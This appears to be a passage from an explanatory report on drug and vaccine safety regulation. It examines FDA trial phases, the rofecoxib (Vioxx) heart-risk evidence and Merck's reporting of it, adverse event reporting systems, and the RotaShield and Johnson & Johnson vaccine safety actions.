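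### Trial phases as a staged release

Firms test a new drug on successively larger groups of people, with a decision between stages. The sizes below are the FDA's typical figures.

| Stage | Typical size | Main purpose | Harm rate that a trial with no cases cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers | Finding a tolerable dose | Up to about 1 in 33 |
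| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | First evidence that the drug works, and common side effects | Up to about 1 in 100 |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Comparison with a placebo or an existing drug | Up to about 1 in 1,000 |

(The last column applies the rule of three to 100, 300 and 3,000 people and assumes that all of them take the drug. In a trial with a comparison group only some of them do, so the real limits are looser.)

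Before the first human dose, the firm must file an application and wait 30 days, during which the FDA can block the trial. An ethics committee (an institutional review board) must also approve it. The firm then mostly decides for itself whether the results of each phase justify the next, though it usually meets the FDA before phase 3 to discuss what that phase needs to show. The agency can halt a trial at any time. Many large trials also have a data and safety monitoring board, a panel of outsiders who can see which patients received which treatment and can recommend stopping early. By the FDA's estimates, about 70% of drugs advance from phase 1, a third from phase 2 and a little over a quarter from phase 3.

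From one trial phase to the next, the number of people taking a drug typically rises three- to tenfold. After approval, it can rise by a factor of thousands without the firm needing further permission. About 5,000 people had taken rofecoxib in the trials that the FDA reviewed before approving it in May 1999. By September 2004, more than 80 million people had taken it.

### Why firms pay for the evidence

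Rebecca Eisenberg, a law professor at the University of Michigan, has argued that people should value the FDA for making firms run trials at least as much as for keeping bad drugs off the market. Large trials are expensive, and once the results are public, rival firms, insurers and doctors can use them for free. The results may also hurt sales. Without regulation, a firm will therefore produce less evidence than patients would want. Making the right to sell a drug depend on trial evidence gives the firm a reason to run trials, and patents and similar exclusive rights let it recover the cost.

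Syed goes further in a 2025 *Yale Law Journal* article, treating a new drug as two separate pieces of knowledge, the compound and the clinical data showing that it is safe and effective. In Syed's view, the data drive the economics of the industry. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Innovation Politics at the FDA* (2026) notes that FDA experts have made the information argument for years, against the rival view that the agency is a barrier to innovation.

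*Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* followed 37 drugs that the FDA had approved without asking for further clinical studies. As Mezher (2019) reported in *Study Finds Few Voluntary Postapproval Trials for First Approved Indication*, the makers rarely went on to study a drug in the use for which the FDA had first approved it. This fits Eisenberg's argument, since a trial in an already approved use can only confirm or reduce what the firm is already allowed to claim.

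The argument is limited, though, because firms produce the evidence the regulator asks for, and in 1999 the FDA had not asked Merck for a long trial measuring heart attacks.

### A painkiller designed to spare the stomach

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as naproxen and ibuprofen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 contributes to pain and swelling, while COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, so the older drugs can cause ulcers and bleeding. Rofecoxib blocks COX-2 and largely leaves COX-1 alone. But blood vessels use COX-2 to make prostacyclin, which keeps them open and stops platelets from clumping. Rofecoxib reduced prostacyclin without reducing thromboxane, the platelet product that promotes clots. Garret FitzGerald and colleagues reported the drop in prostacyclin in healthy volunteers the year the FDA approved the drug.

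Berman (2021) gives another reason to watch for heart attacks: rheumatoid arthritis, one of the diseases rofecoxib treats, often occurs with cardiovascular disease. But the approval trials could hardly have shown whether the drug raised the risk. They mostly lasted between six weeks and a year, and people in the comparison groups of rofecoxib trials had only about 1.5 heart attacks per 1,000 patients per year. Assuming the 5,000 people took the drug for three months on average, about two of them would have had a heart attack if the drug was harmless, and about four if it doubled the risk. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

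In a reply to the article *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, a lawyer for Merck pointed out that about 60 trials with some 10,000 patients had shown no significant heart risk by the time of approval. But those trials were short and would probably have shown none even if the drug was dangerous.

### VIGOR and APPROVe

Merck then ran a larger trial, VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research), to show that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach. The 8,076 participants, who had rheumatoid arthritis, received either naproxen or 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use. The rofecoxib group had fewer stomach problems, but 0.5% had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, the FDA received these results in June 2000, 13 months after approval.

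VIGOR had no placebo group, presumably because few people with rheumatoid arthritis could go for months without a painkiller. Its result could therefore mean that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck preferred the second explanation. But to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, and the combined observational studies of naproxen showed a reduction of about 14%.

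*Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004) is a cardiologist's account of what followed. The FDA convened an advisory committee in February 2001. In a press release that May, Merck said it "reconfirms" the drug's favourable cardiovascular safety. The company was spending more than $100 million a year on advertising the drug to the public. In August, Topol and two colleagues called for a trial designed to measure the heart risk, ideally in people with coronary disease, but nobody ran one. The FDA added cardiovascular information to the label in April 2002. Topol blames the agency for not ordering the trial, although before the 2007 law it had little power to require a new safety trial of a drug already on sale.

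The decisive evidence against rofecoxib came from APPROVe, a Merck trial testing whether the drug prevented colon polyps. It assigned 2,586 people who had already had a polyp removed to take 25 mg of rofecoxib or a placebo daily for three years. A committee that did not know who had received which pill judged every suspected clot. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported that 46 people on rofecoxib had a confirmed heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, against 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). The outside safety board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, about two months before the trial's planned end.

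When researchers pooled the earlier arthritis and back-pain trials of rofecoxib, those lasting less than six months showed about the same excess of heart attacks as the longer ones. This conflicted with the claim by Bresalier and colleagues, repeated by Merck, that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months. Such a delay would have explained why the shorter trials had not detected it.

### Evidence already in hand

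In a 2009 study, Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine and five colleagues examined when Merck's own placebo-controlled trials could have revealed the danger. They combined the results of 30 such trials, covering 20,152 people, in the order they became available. They counted deaths from any cause together with clotting events such as heart attacks.

| Data available by | Rate on rofecoxib relative to placebo | 95% confidence interval |
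|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 |

Mount Sinai's press release *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been Identified Sooner* says the risk could have been identified nearly four years before the withdrawal. That is a generous reading of the first row, which chance could explain. The second row barely reaches the usual significance threshold, and repeated tests on accumulating data will cross that threshold by chance more than one time in twenty. By April 2002, though, the excess risk was fairly clear, and the drug stayed on sale for another 29 months. The release also discloses that all six researchers had been paid consultants for people suing Merck, which gave them access to the data.

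Merck's trials against other painkillers had produced similar results earlier. In the arthritis and back-pain trials completed by the end of 2000, people on rofecoxib had 2.3 times as many heart attacks as people in the comparison groups, with 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients. Much of the excess came from VIGOR. In the comparisons with placebo alone, the ratio was 1.04, with an interval from 0.34 to 3.12, so one could still argue that naproxen had protected patients against heart attacks. Ross's analysis is more useful here because it does not involve naproxen.

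Merck had more alarming results from its trials of whether rofecoxib slowed Alzheimer's disease. In an internal memo in April 2001, one of its statisticians combined the deaths in two of those trials. There had been 34 among 1,069 people on rofecoxib and 12 among 1,078 on placebo, about three times the risk after adjustment for age and sex. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) compares that memo with the data Merck sent the FDA in July, which showed 29 deaths on rofecoxib and 17 on placebo.

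The figures differed because deaths were counted differently. The July figures mostly left out people who died more than two weeks after they stopped taking the pills. The April analysis included deaths in each group whether or not the person was still on the drug. Statisticians call this intention-to-treat analysis and generally prefer it. If a drug damages people's hearts and they stop taking it because they feel unwell, counting only deaths on treatment will miss some of the harm.

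The FDA noticed an excess of deaths even in the July figures. In December 2001 it asked whether the board monitoring the trials' safety knew about the excess, and whether continuing the unfinished trial was ethical. Merck answered that this trial had no such board and that the differences were small and probably due to chance. Merck gave the agency the intention-to-treat data in 2003. The trial continued for about two years after the April memo, during which 20 people taking rofecoxib and 12 taking placebo died. Kronmal had worked for a lawyer suing Merck, but anyone can check the memo and the FDA's letter.

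By the end of 2001, Merck had enough evidence from controlled trials to justify at least a dedicated trial, and the FDA had a good part of that evidence. Neither kept a running total across trials. When a firm finishes phase 3, it has to assemble everything it knows for the FDA's decision, but nobody faced a comparable deadline for assembling the results that arrived afterwards.

### Reports and health records

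By 2002 the FDA had received some 31,000 reports of serious harm in people taking rofecoxib, but these did not settle whether the drug caused heart disease. According to Pink Sheet's *Limitations Of FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System Highlighted By Vioxx* (2004), Steven Galson, the acting head of the FDA's drug centre, said on the day of the withdrawal that it was "almost impossible" to separate drug-induced heart disease from the millions of ordinary cases. Merck's head of research said that the worldwide reports had shown nothing of concern.

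They may both have underestimated reports of side effects. In France, by the end of 2001, serious clotting problems made up a markedly larger share of the reports about rofecoxib than of the reports about other drugs. But the VIGOR trial had been published a year earlier, and doctors who have read about a danger are more likely to report it.

Health records offer a better prospect. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, used British general practitioners' records to find 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure while the drug was on sale. They first compared these patients with similar users who had none of these events. Over the whole period, people currently taking the drug had an 18% higher risk than people who had stopped, but the difference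 became statistically significant only with three years of data. They then compared each patient's rofecoxib use in the three months before the event with their use in earlier three-month periods. This case-crossover design controls for everything about a person that stays the same, such as sex or long-standing illness. It gave a signal after two years, with a risk almost four times as high.

That second result is probably weaker than it looks. Use of a newly launched drug grows each month, so a patient is more likely to be taking it in the latest period than in an earlier one, even if the drug causes no harm. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that rising use inflates their estimate, and over the full five years the figure falls to 1.83. They also knew which harm to look for. Even at face value, a signal two years after the British launch would have come in May 2001, almost a year after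 Merck gave the VIGOR results to the FDA, so controlled trials provided both the warning and the proof first.

### How many people rofecoxib harmed

In APPROVe, by Topol's figures, 16 more people in every 1,000 had a heart attack or stroke on rofecoxib than on placebo. Moslemzadeh and colleagues multiply this by 80 million users to get a potential 1.3 million extra events worldwide, which is surely too high. People in APPROVe took the drug for 2.4 years on average, so to reach 1.3 million at the trial's rate, all 80 million users would have had to take it for more than two years, but many took it for a few weeks after an injury or an operation.

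*Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), by David Graham of the FDA and colleagues, gave a more careful estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States, based on the records of patients at Kaiser Permanente, a large health provider in California. The estimate depends on how much the drug multiplied the risk at each dose, which nobody knows precisely, but the order of magnitude is plausible.

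Trials recruit healthier people than those who later take the drug, so they understate how many heart attacks a drug like rofecoxib causes. More than 40% of the rofecoxib users in Tennessee's Medicaid programme had a history of cardiovascular disease, and their rate of heart attacks was eight times that of people in the trials. If the drug slightly more than doubled everyone's risk, it would cause one extra heart attack a year for every 556 people like those in the trials, and one for every 70 people like those in Tennessee.

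### How often approval misses a hazard

Rofecoxib was an extreme case of a common problem. Nearly a third of the 222 new drugs in the study Brennan reported, by Nicholas Downing and colleagues, were later subject to a significant safety action, and the median delay from approval to the first action was 4.2 years. Of the 123 actions, 61 were boxed warnings, 59 were safety communications and only three were withdrawals. The FDA seldom approved a drug that later proved too dangerous to sell, but it much more often approved one without knowing something doctors needed to know. Some risks take far longer than four years to identify. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older study in which a new drug had about a 20% chance of acquiring a boxed warning or being withdrawn over 25 years, and half of the new boxed warnings came after the drug's seventh year.

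The delay was shorter, at 2.2 years, for the 52 cancer drugs in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. Accelerated approval lets a firm sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early marker, such as a shrinking tumour, on condition that it later shows a real benefit. Of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up study included a safety analysis, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Studying safety more closely probably reveals more harm, though the FDA may also have asked for safety analyses of the drugs it was already worried about.

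### Studies promised for later

When the FDA approves a drug with questions still open, the answers depend on later studies. Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies*, checked on 614 studies that the FDA had required for new drugs in 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, firms had completed 54% of them. Another 16% were on schedule, 9% were late and 20% had not started. Neglect doesn't explain all of the unfinished studies, since some questions take more than six years to answer. But firms had little to fear from being late. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported the FDA's objections to the article and searched the agency's warning letters since 2012. It found one about a late post-approval study, sent to Merck over its diabetes drugs Januvia and Janumet. Woloshin and colleagues did credit the FDA with better oversight since the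 2007 law.

Confirmatory trials after accelerated approval can be delayed in the same way. Drug Topics' *Post-approval studies aren't being conducted* describes Folotyn, a lymphoma drug that the FDA approved in 2009. Eight years later, both trials meant to confirm its benefit were delayed. A firm already selling its drug has little reason to hurry, and recruitment gets harder because patients who can get the drug from their doctor have less reason to accept a one-in-two chance of a placebo.

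Most firms eventually resolve the question. By April 2025, 33 of the 52 cancer drugs had full approval for their first use, 11 had lost approval for it and eight were still waiting. Full approval doesn't always mean that a drug has been shown to help patients live longer or feel better, because the FDA sometimes accepts another early marker as confirmation. Since December 2022, the agency has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, which gives firms a reason to start the trial sooner.

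### The cost of waiting

Strict approval also causes deaths, but no one reports them as such. When someone dies because a useful drug is three years late, or because no firm thought it worth developing, people attribute the death to the disease.

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) was the first serious attempt to measure this loss. Since 1938, firms had needed to prove that a new drug was safe before selling it, and in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress also required them to prove that it worked. According to Peltzman's counts, reproduced in teaching notes from Stanford University, firms introduced an average of 42 new chemical compounds a year as drugs from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He estimated that patients lost much more by not having the missing drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the net effect was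 like a tax of 5 to 10% on all drug purchases.

The estimate met resistance at once. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it in the same journal, and a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" policy experts gave this line of work.

The law may not have caused the whole fall in drug introductions. They also declined in Britain during the 1960s, though less steeply, and Britain had no such law. Thalidomide had frightened firms and doctors everywhere. Peltzman's estimate of the savings is even more doubtful, because it relied partly on demand. He reasoned that doctors would find out if a drug did not work and prescribe less of it, so steady sales suggested that little money had been wasted. This assumes that doctors learn from ordinary practice what a drug does. Rofecoxib's sales were still above $2 billion a year when a trial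 ended them, and noticing that a drug does nothing is at least as hard for a doctor as noticing that it slightly raises the risk of a common disease. Peltzman was also measuring the cost of proving that drugs work, so his figure is weak evidence about the cost of longer safety trials.

Later work has found better evidence for parts of the case. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, examines two recent changes. After 2017 the FDA made it easier to bring generic drugs to market, and the benefit of lower prices outweighed the weaker incentive for new research. In 2020 it authorised Covid vaccines unusually quickly, with enormous net benefits. The vaccine example is strong evidence that delay does serious harm, but weaker evidence for demanding less proof, because the makers still ran trials with tens of thousands of people and saved time largely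 by overlapping the stages and manufacturing in advance. In Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue more bluntly that the 1962 law caused more deaths than thalidomide did, by depriving people of drugs for six decades.

The harm from delaying a drug depends heavily on what patients can take in the meantime. APPROVe enrolled its first patient in February 2000 and produced its result in September 2004. If the FDA had required such a trial before approving rofecoxib, sales would have started about four or five years later, if at all. People with arthritis would have kept taking naproxen and ibuprofen, and some would have had bleeding ulcers that rofecoxib might have prevented. That harm is real but small next to the 88,000 cases of heart disease attributed to rofecoxib. For the first effective drug against a fatal cancer, the same delay could easily kill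 more people than the drug's side effects would, which is why accelerated approval exists.

### What the FDA moved after approval in 2025 and 2026

The FDA traditionally wanted two convincing trials before it approved a drug. In February 2026 two of its leaders, Vinay Prasad and the commissioner, Martin Makary, announced that one would normally be enough. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) says that a firm must back its single trial with other evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts, animal studies or results from related drugs. Congress had allowed approval on this basis since 1997, and according to BioPharma Dive, more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 had only one main trial. The announcement therefore partly made a common exception into the rule. The agency was also expanding its collection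 of data after approval and kept the right to ask for two trials.

*Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior FDA officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that Prasad and Makary had predicted a surge in drug development without citing any evidence.

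The second trial served mainly to confirm that a drug worked, but it also doubled the number of people in whom a side effect could appear. If a firm gives its drug to 1,000 people in each of two trials and none suffers a given harm, the rule of three puts the rate of that harm below about 1 in 670, compared with 1 in 333 for a single trial. The FDA could make up the difference by asking for a larger single trial or a separate safety study.

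Another change goes much further for a small number of products. Under the "plausible mechanism" route, which FDA leaders described in November 2025, the agency can approve treatments for very rare conditions, including some tailored to a single patient's genes, after only a handful of people have received them. Approval rests on evidence that the treatment corrects a known biological cause and that the patients improve. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm advising drug companies, warns that safety data may be limited at approval and advises companies to plan early how they will collect more. Few of these patients have another treatment, so there is a strong case for treating them before more is known about safety. But even if all of them are followed for years, there may never be enough patients to reveal a harm that affects one in fifty.

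## Adverse event reports and two vaccines

Adverse event reports did little to settle whether ephedra or rofecoxib was dangerous, but reports about two vaccines led American officials to halt use of one after ten months and the other after six weeks. The reported harms were unusually easy to connect to a vaccine, and doctors already had some reason to look for them.

### What a report contains

The FDA receives about 6 million adverse event reports a year, on products ranging from heart drugs to pet food. Until 2026 it kept those about drugs in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) and those about vaccines in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which it runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Patients, relatives and doctors can all report, and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. American doctors usually don't have to report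 suspected drug reactions, but the FDA required them to report every death and certain other serious events after Covid-19 vaccination.

A report typically gives the person's age and sex, the product, the dates and a description of what happened. Staff translate the description into standard medical terms so that a computer can count the reported events. They also ask for medical records for serious vaccine reports, and seek death certificates and autopsy results for deaths.

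*Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021) reviews the first 13,725 VAERS reports about that vaccine. Americans had received about 8 million doses by then. About 97% of the reports described non-serious reactions, mostly headaches, fevers and chills. Of 79 reports of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, reviewers had confirmed four and were still checking four more. The reports also included 88 deaths. The reviewers connected three of them with the vaccine, but they had death certificates for only 12, and in 34 cases they knew little more than that the person had been found dead.

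The 88 reported deaths were far fewer than would be expected even if the vaccine had caused none. American adults die at a rate of a little over 1% a year, so about 1,700 in every 8 million die in an ordinary week. People close to death seldom get vaccinated, so the expected number is lower, but even a quarter of 1,700 would be several times 88. Doctors evidently reported only a small share of the deaths that followed vaccination, although they were required to report them all. The count therefore could not show whether the vaccine was killing people, and reviewers had to look at what each person died of.

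### Reported more often than expected

For most drugs nobody has a reliable number of users, so analysts compare reports with other reports. The proportional reporting ratio is the share of a drug's reports that mention a given harm, divided by the same share for all other drugs. If 20 of a new drug's 400 reports mention liver failure, its share is 5%. If the share for all other drugs is 0.5%, the ratio is 10. A common rule of thumb treats a ratio of at least 2, with at least three reports of the harm, as a signal. The French comparison of rofecoxib with other drugs used this general approach.

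The ratio depends on everything else that people report about the drug. If a television programme prompts 2,000 of the drug's users to report headaches, liver failure's share of reports drops to 20 in 2,400, or 0.8%. The ratio then falls to 1.7 and the signal disappears, although the drug is no safer for the liver.

Publicity can also create a signal. In *Association of Cerebral Venous Thrombosis with mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines*, Park, Park and colleagues (2022) found 756 reports of clots in the brain's veins among 1.15 million reports about the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in the World Health Organization's database, enough for a statistical signal. But by 2022 doctors had read about such clots after two other Covid-19 vaccines, so they were presumably readier to report any they saw.

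Under a CDC operating procedure for the Covid-19 vaccines, the CDC and FDA listed in advance the harms that most concerned them, such as stroke, seizures and anaphylaxis. In addition to analysing reports statistically, they had clinicians read each report of those harms.

### How many harms go unreported

The usual figure for under-reporting comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), which covers 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers looked intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%, so doctors reported only about one in seven even of these.

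Reporting rates vary widely around the average. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a Canadian study found reports for 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin peels off in sheets. At one Australian hospital, staff had reported 72% of severe skin reactions.

*The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 2020) estimated the share of adverse events reported to VAERS by dividing the rate of reports by the true rate of the same event. The true rates came from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a partnership between the CDC and several large health-care organisations whose electronic records link each patient's vaccinations to later diagnoses. VAERS captured between 13% and 76% of anaphylaxis cases, depending on the vaccine. Earlier researchers had estimated that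 it captured 68% of polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine and under 1% of rashes after the measles vaccine.

Some of these estimates are fragile. Miller and colleagues estimated that reports captured 64% of cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, after the HPV vaccine. But their reference rate came from a single case in 2.8 million doses, so the true share could be very different.

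Their figures for the 2009 swine flu vaccine are more useful because they show how much reporting depends on who is asked to report. VAERS captured about 55% of Guillain–Barré cases among men in the US military and 15% among civilian men of the same ages, possibly because of military reporting policy. Raw reporting rates would therefore have made the same vaccine look nearly four times as dangerous to servicemen. Officials also promoted reporting heavily that year, and VAERS captured 76% of anaphylaxis cases after the swine flu vaccine, compared with 13% after ordinary flu vaccines.

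### RotaShield: what the trials had seen

RotaShield, a vaccine made by Wyeth, protected infants against rotavirus. The FDA licensed it on 31 August 1998. At the time, rotavirus sent about 50,000 American children to hospital each year with severe diarrhoea and killed 20 to 40 of them.

Before RotaShield was licensed, researchers had noticed a few cases of intussusception, in which one segment of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. In trials, five cases occurred among 10,054 infants who received RotaShield or a related vaccine, and one among 4,633 who received a placebo. Because the vaccine group was more than twice as large, chance alone would have put about four of the six cases there. The CDC later estimated that RotaShield caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. At that rate, the trials should have produced only one or two extra cases in total, so they were far too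 small to show the risk.

The suspicion from the premarket trials still led the maker to list intussusception on RotaShield's package insert as a possible side effect, and led the CDC's vaccine advisers to ask for surveillance after licensing. Officials therefore knew which harm to count when sales began.

### RotaShield: fifteen reports

*Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) reports that the CDC began a formal investigation on 27 May 1999, after VAERS had received nine reports of intussusception. By 7 July there were 15. On 16 July the CDC recommended postponing the vaccine, and Wyeth stopped shipping it.

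The 15 reports of intussusception often credited with stopping RotaShield were about the number to expect if the vaccine was harmless, as the CDC explained in *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999). Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses. In New York, before the vaccine existed, 51 in every 100,000 infants were hospitalized with intussusception each year. At that rate, 14 to 16 cases would occur in the week after a dose by coincidence. Only 11 of the reported infants vaccinated before June had fallen ill within a week.

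The CDC took the reports seriously for two reasons. Its staff knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see, so a reported count equal to the expected number probably meant that the true count was higher. (The expected number was also too high, since intussusception is much rarer at two months, when infants get their first dose, than at six months.) They could also check other data. Kaiser Permanente in Northern California could search the hospital records of 9,802 vaccinated infants, and Minnesota's health department was tracking every confirmed case in the state. In both places, the rate in the week after a dose was about 300 per 100,000 infants a year, about six times the New York figure.

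Those two rates were based on one infant at Kaiser and three in Minnesota. Neither was statistically significant, and the CDC said the evidence did not establish a cause. It acted anyway, partly because the next rotavirus season was four to six months away, so infants would lose little protection from a delay while researchers worked.

The investigators then compared more than 400 infants with intussusception in 19 states with healthy infants of similar ages. *Intussusception, Infection, and Immunization* (Kombo, Gerber and colleagues, 2001) gives the preliminary results. The odds of intussusception were 25 times as high three to seven days after a first dose (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 65), but only 1.8 times as high over the whole period. A separate study of health-plan records estimated one extra case per 5,000 to 10,000 vaccinated infants. The trials had pointed to the right harm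 by luck, since the five vaccinated infants who developed intussusception in them had all fallen ill after a second or third dose, whereas the danger came mainly after the first.

The CDC's advisers withdrew their recommendation on 22 October 1999, less than 14 months after licensing, and the maker took the vaccine off the market. Officials had measured the risk five months after the first cluster of reports, a process that took researchers more than 20 years for phenylpropanolamine.

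### How publicity changed the count

By December 1999, VAERS held 99 reports of intussusception after RotaShield, up from 15 in July, although hardly anyone had received the vaccine in between. Parents and doctors had heard the news and reported cases they had not reported before. Sixty of the 99 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose.

*Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) used a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many cases VAERS had missed. If an independent study finds 100 cases and 47 of them also appear in VAERS, then VAERS has probably caught about 47% of all cases. The estimate for RotaShield was 47%. If that rate applies to the 60 early cases, about 130 infants fell ill within a week of a dose. Only 12 of them were in the database when the CDC decided to act, which is roughly one in ten and much closer to Hazell and Shakir's figure. The 47% is higher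 because it includes reports made after the alarm.

The surge in reports was useful here because it brought in real cases with dates that investigators could check, but it would have misled anyone who read it as a trend. Reporting also tends to be high when a drug is new, which epidemiologists call the Weber effect, so a falling count may only mean that doctors have become used to the product.

### Was stopping RotaShield the right decision?

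Even when a hazard is found quickly, regulators still have to decide what to do about it. If 90% of American infants had received RotaShield every year, it would have caused roughly 350 to 700 cases of intussusception, but in trials it had prevented almost all hospital admissions for rotavirus. The advisers gave weight to oral rehydration, which can prevent most severe complications of the disease. That argument was reasonable for the United States but weak for countries where rotavirus was killing some 600,000 young children a year.

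The CDC acknowledged that its decision might not suit such countries, but no other country had licensed RotaShield, and nobody used it after October 1999. Even in those countries, the case for continuing to use it was not overwhelming, because an infant with a blocked bowel is more likely to die where surgery is hard to reach. Still, the next rotavirus vaccine did not reach the American market until 2006, and children elsewhere also had to wait.

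### Johnson & Johnson: six reports

The FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's single-dose Covid-19 vaccine on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, after 6.8 million doses, the CDC and FDA recommended pausing its use. Schuchat and Marks (2021) explained in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* that six women aged 18 to 48 had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, 6 to 13 days after vaccination. All six also had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form.

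Six cases of clotting alone would have been hard to interpret. Estimates of how often such clots occur range from 2 to 16 per million people a year, according to *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after COVID-19 Vaccination*. At those rates, chance would produce between 0.5 and 4 cases among 6.8 million people over two weeks. But dangerous clotting combined with low platelets has a background rate close to zero, apart from a rare reaction to the blood thinner heparin, so six cases were startling.

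Doctors were also already alert to the syndrome. European regulators had received 222 reports of clots in the brain or abdomen among 34 million people who had taken AstraZeneca's vaccine. That might have been a normal number, but many of the patients also had low platelets, and researchers had described the syndrome in the *New England Journal of Medicine* four days before the American pause. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, like AstraZeneca's, was built on a modified adenovirus, a type of cold virus, and one case had occurred in its main trial, in a man. Because each person had a single dose on a recorded date, the gap between dose and symptoms was easy to measure, unlike for most ephedra users.

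No practical trial could have established this clotting risk. The eventual rate was about 3.8 reported cases per million doses, so by the rule of three, a trial would need to vaccinate about 800,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Surveys of vaccinated people would not have found the risk either. The CDC's v-safe program, which texted health questionnaires to volunteers, had received replies from 338,765 recipients of this vaccine. The replies gave the agency extensive data on fatigue and sore arms, but about one clotting case would be expected among that many people.

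The agencies paused vaccination partly so that every hospital would know immediately that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, may be dangerous for these patients. The pause also gave them time to collect more cases. By 21 April there were 15, all confirmed by CDC and FDA doctors from medical records. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) gives a rate of 7.0 cases per million doses for women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 for older women. The CDC's modellers estimated that resuming vaccination would prevent 586 to 1,435 Covid-19 deaths over six months and cause about 26 clotting cases. On 23 April the advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume, with a warning. The four who voted no wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women.

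All 15 patients the agencies knew of in April were women. Oliver, Wallace and colleagues (2022) reported in *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* that there were 54 cases by the end of August, 17 of them in men. Fifteen people who were vaccinated after the pause developed the syndrome, and three of them died. Doctors were better informed by then, but survival did not noticeably improve, probably because severe cases progress so fast. In December 2021 the advisers voted unanimously to recommend the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines instead, which were plentiful by then.

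The pause also reduced the share of American adults willing to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, from 49% beforehand to 19% by 19 April.

### A commoner harm that took longer to find

Johnson & Johnson's vaccine also seems to have caused Guillain–Barré syndrome. The same systems monitored the same people for it, and officials had put it on their list of harms to review. Reports of it were more than twice as common as reports of clots, yet the FDA did not add a warning until July.

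| Vaccine and harm | Frequency after vaccination | Frequency otherwise | Doses given before official action | Time to official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson, clots with low platelets | About 4 reports per million doses | Almost never | 6.8 million | 6 weeks |
| Johnson & Johnson, Guillain–Barré syndrome | About 10 reports per million doses | 10 to 20 per million people a year | About 13 million | 4½ months |
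| RotaShield, intussusception | 100 to 200 extra cases per million infants | About 500 per million infants a year | 1.5 million | 10½ months |

Guillain–Barré syndrome can follow an ordinary infection and can take weeks to appear. Among 13 million people, 15 to 30 would develop it in any six-week period without a vaccine, so the first few reports were weak evidence that the vaccine was the cause. By late July there were about 130 reports, clearly more than expected. RotaShield's harm took longest to detect because doctors gave the vaccine at a slower rate, but it was common enough to show up after far fewer doses.

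All three harms appeared within weeks of a dose, which helped doctors connect them to it. Heart attacks in rofecoxib users did not stand out in this way, nor do many medical implant failures, which can appear years after surgery.

### Bigger trials for the next vaccines

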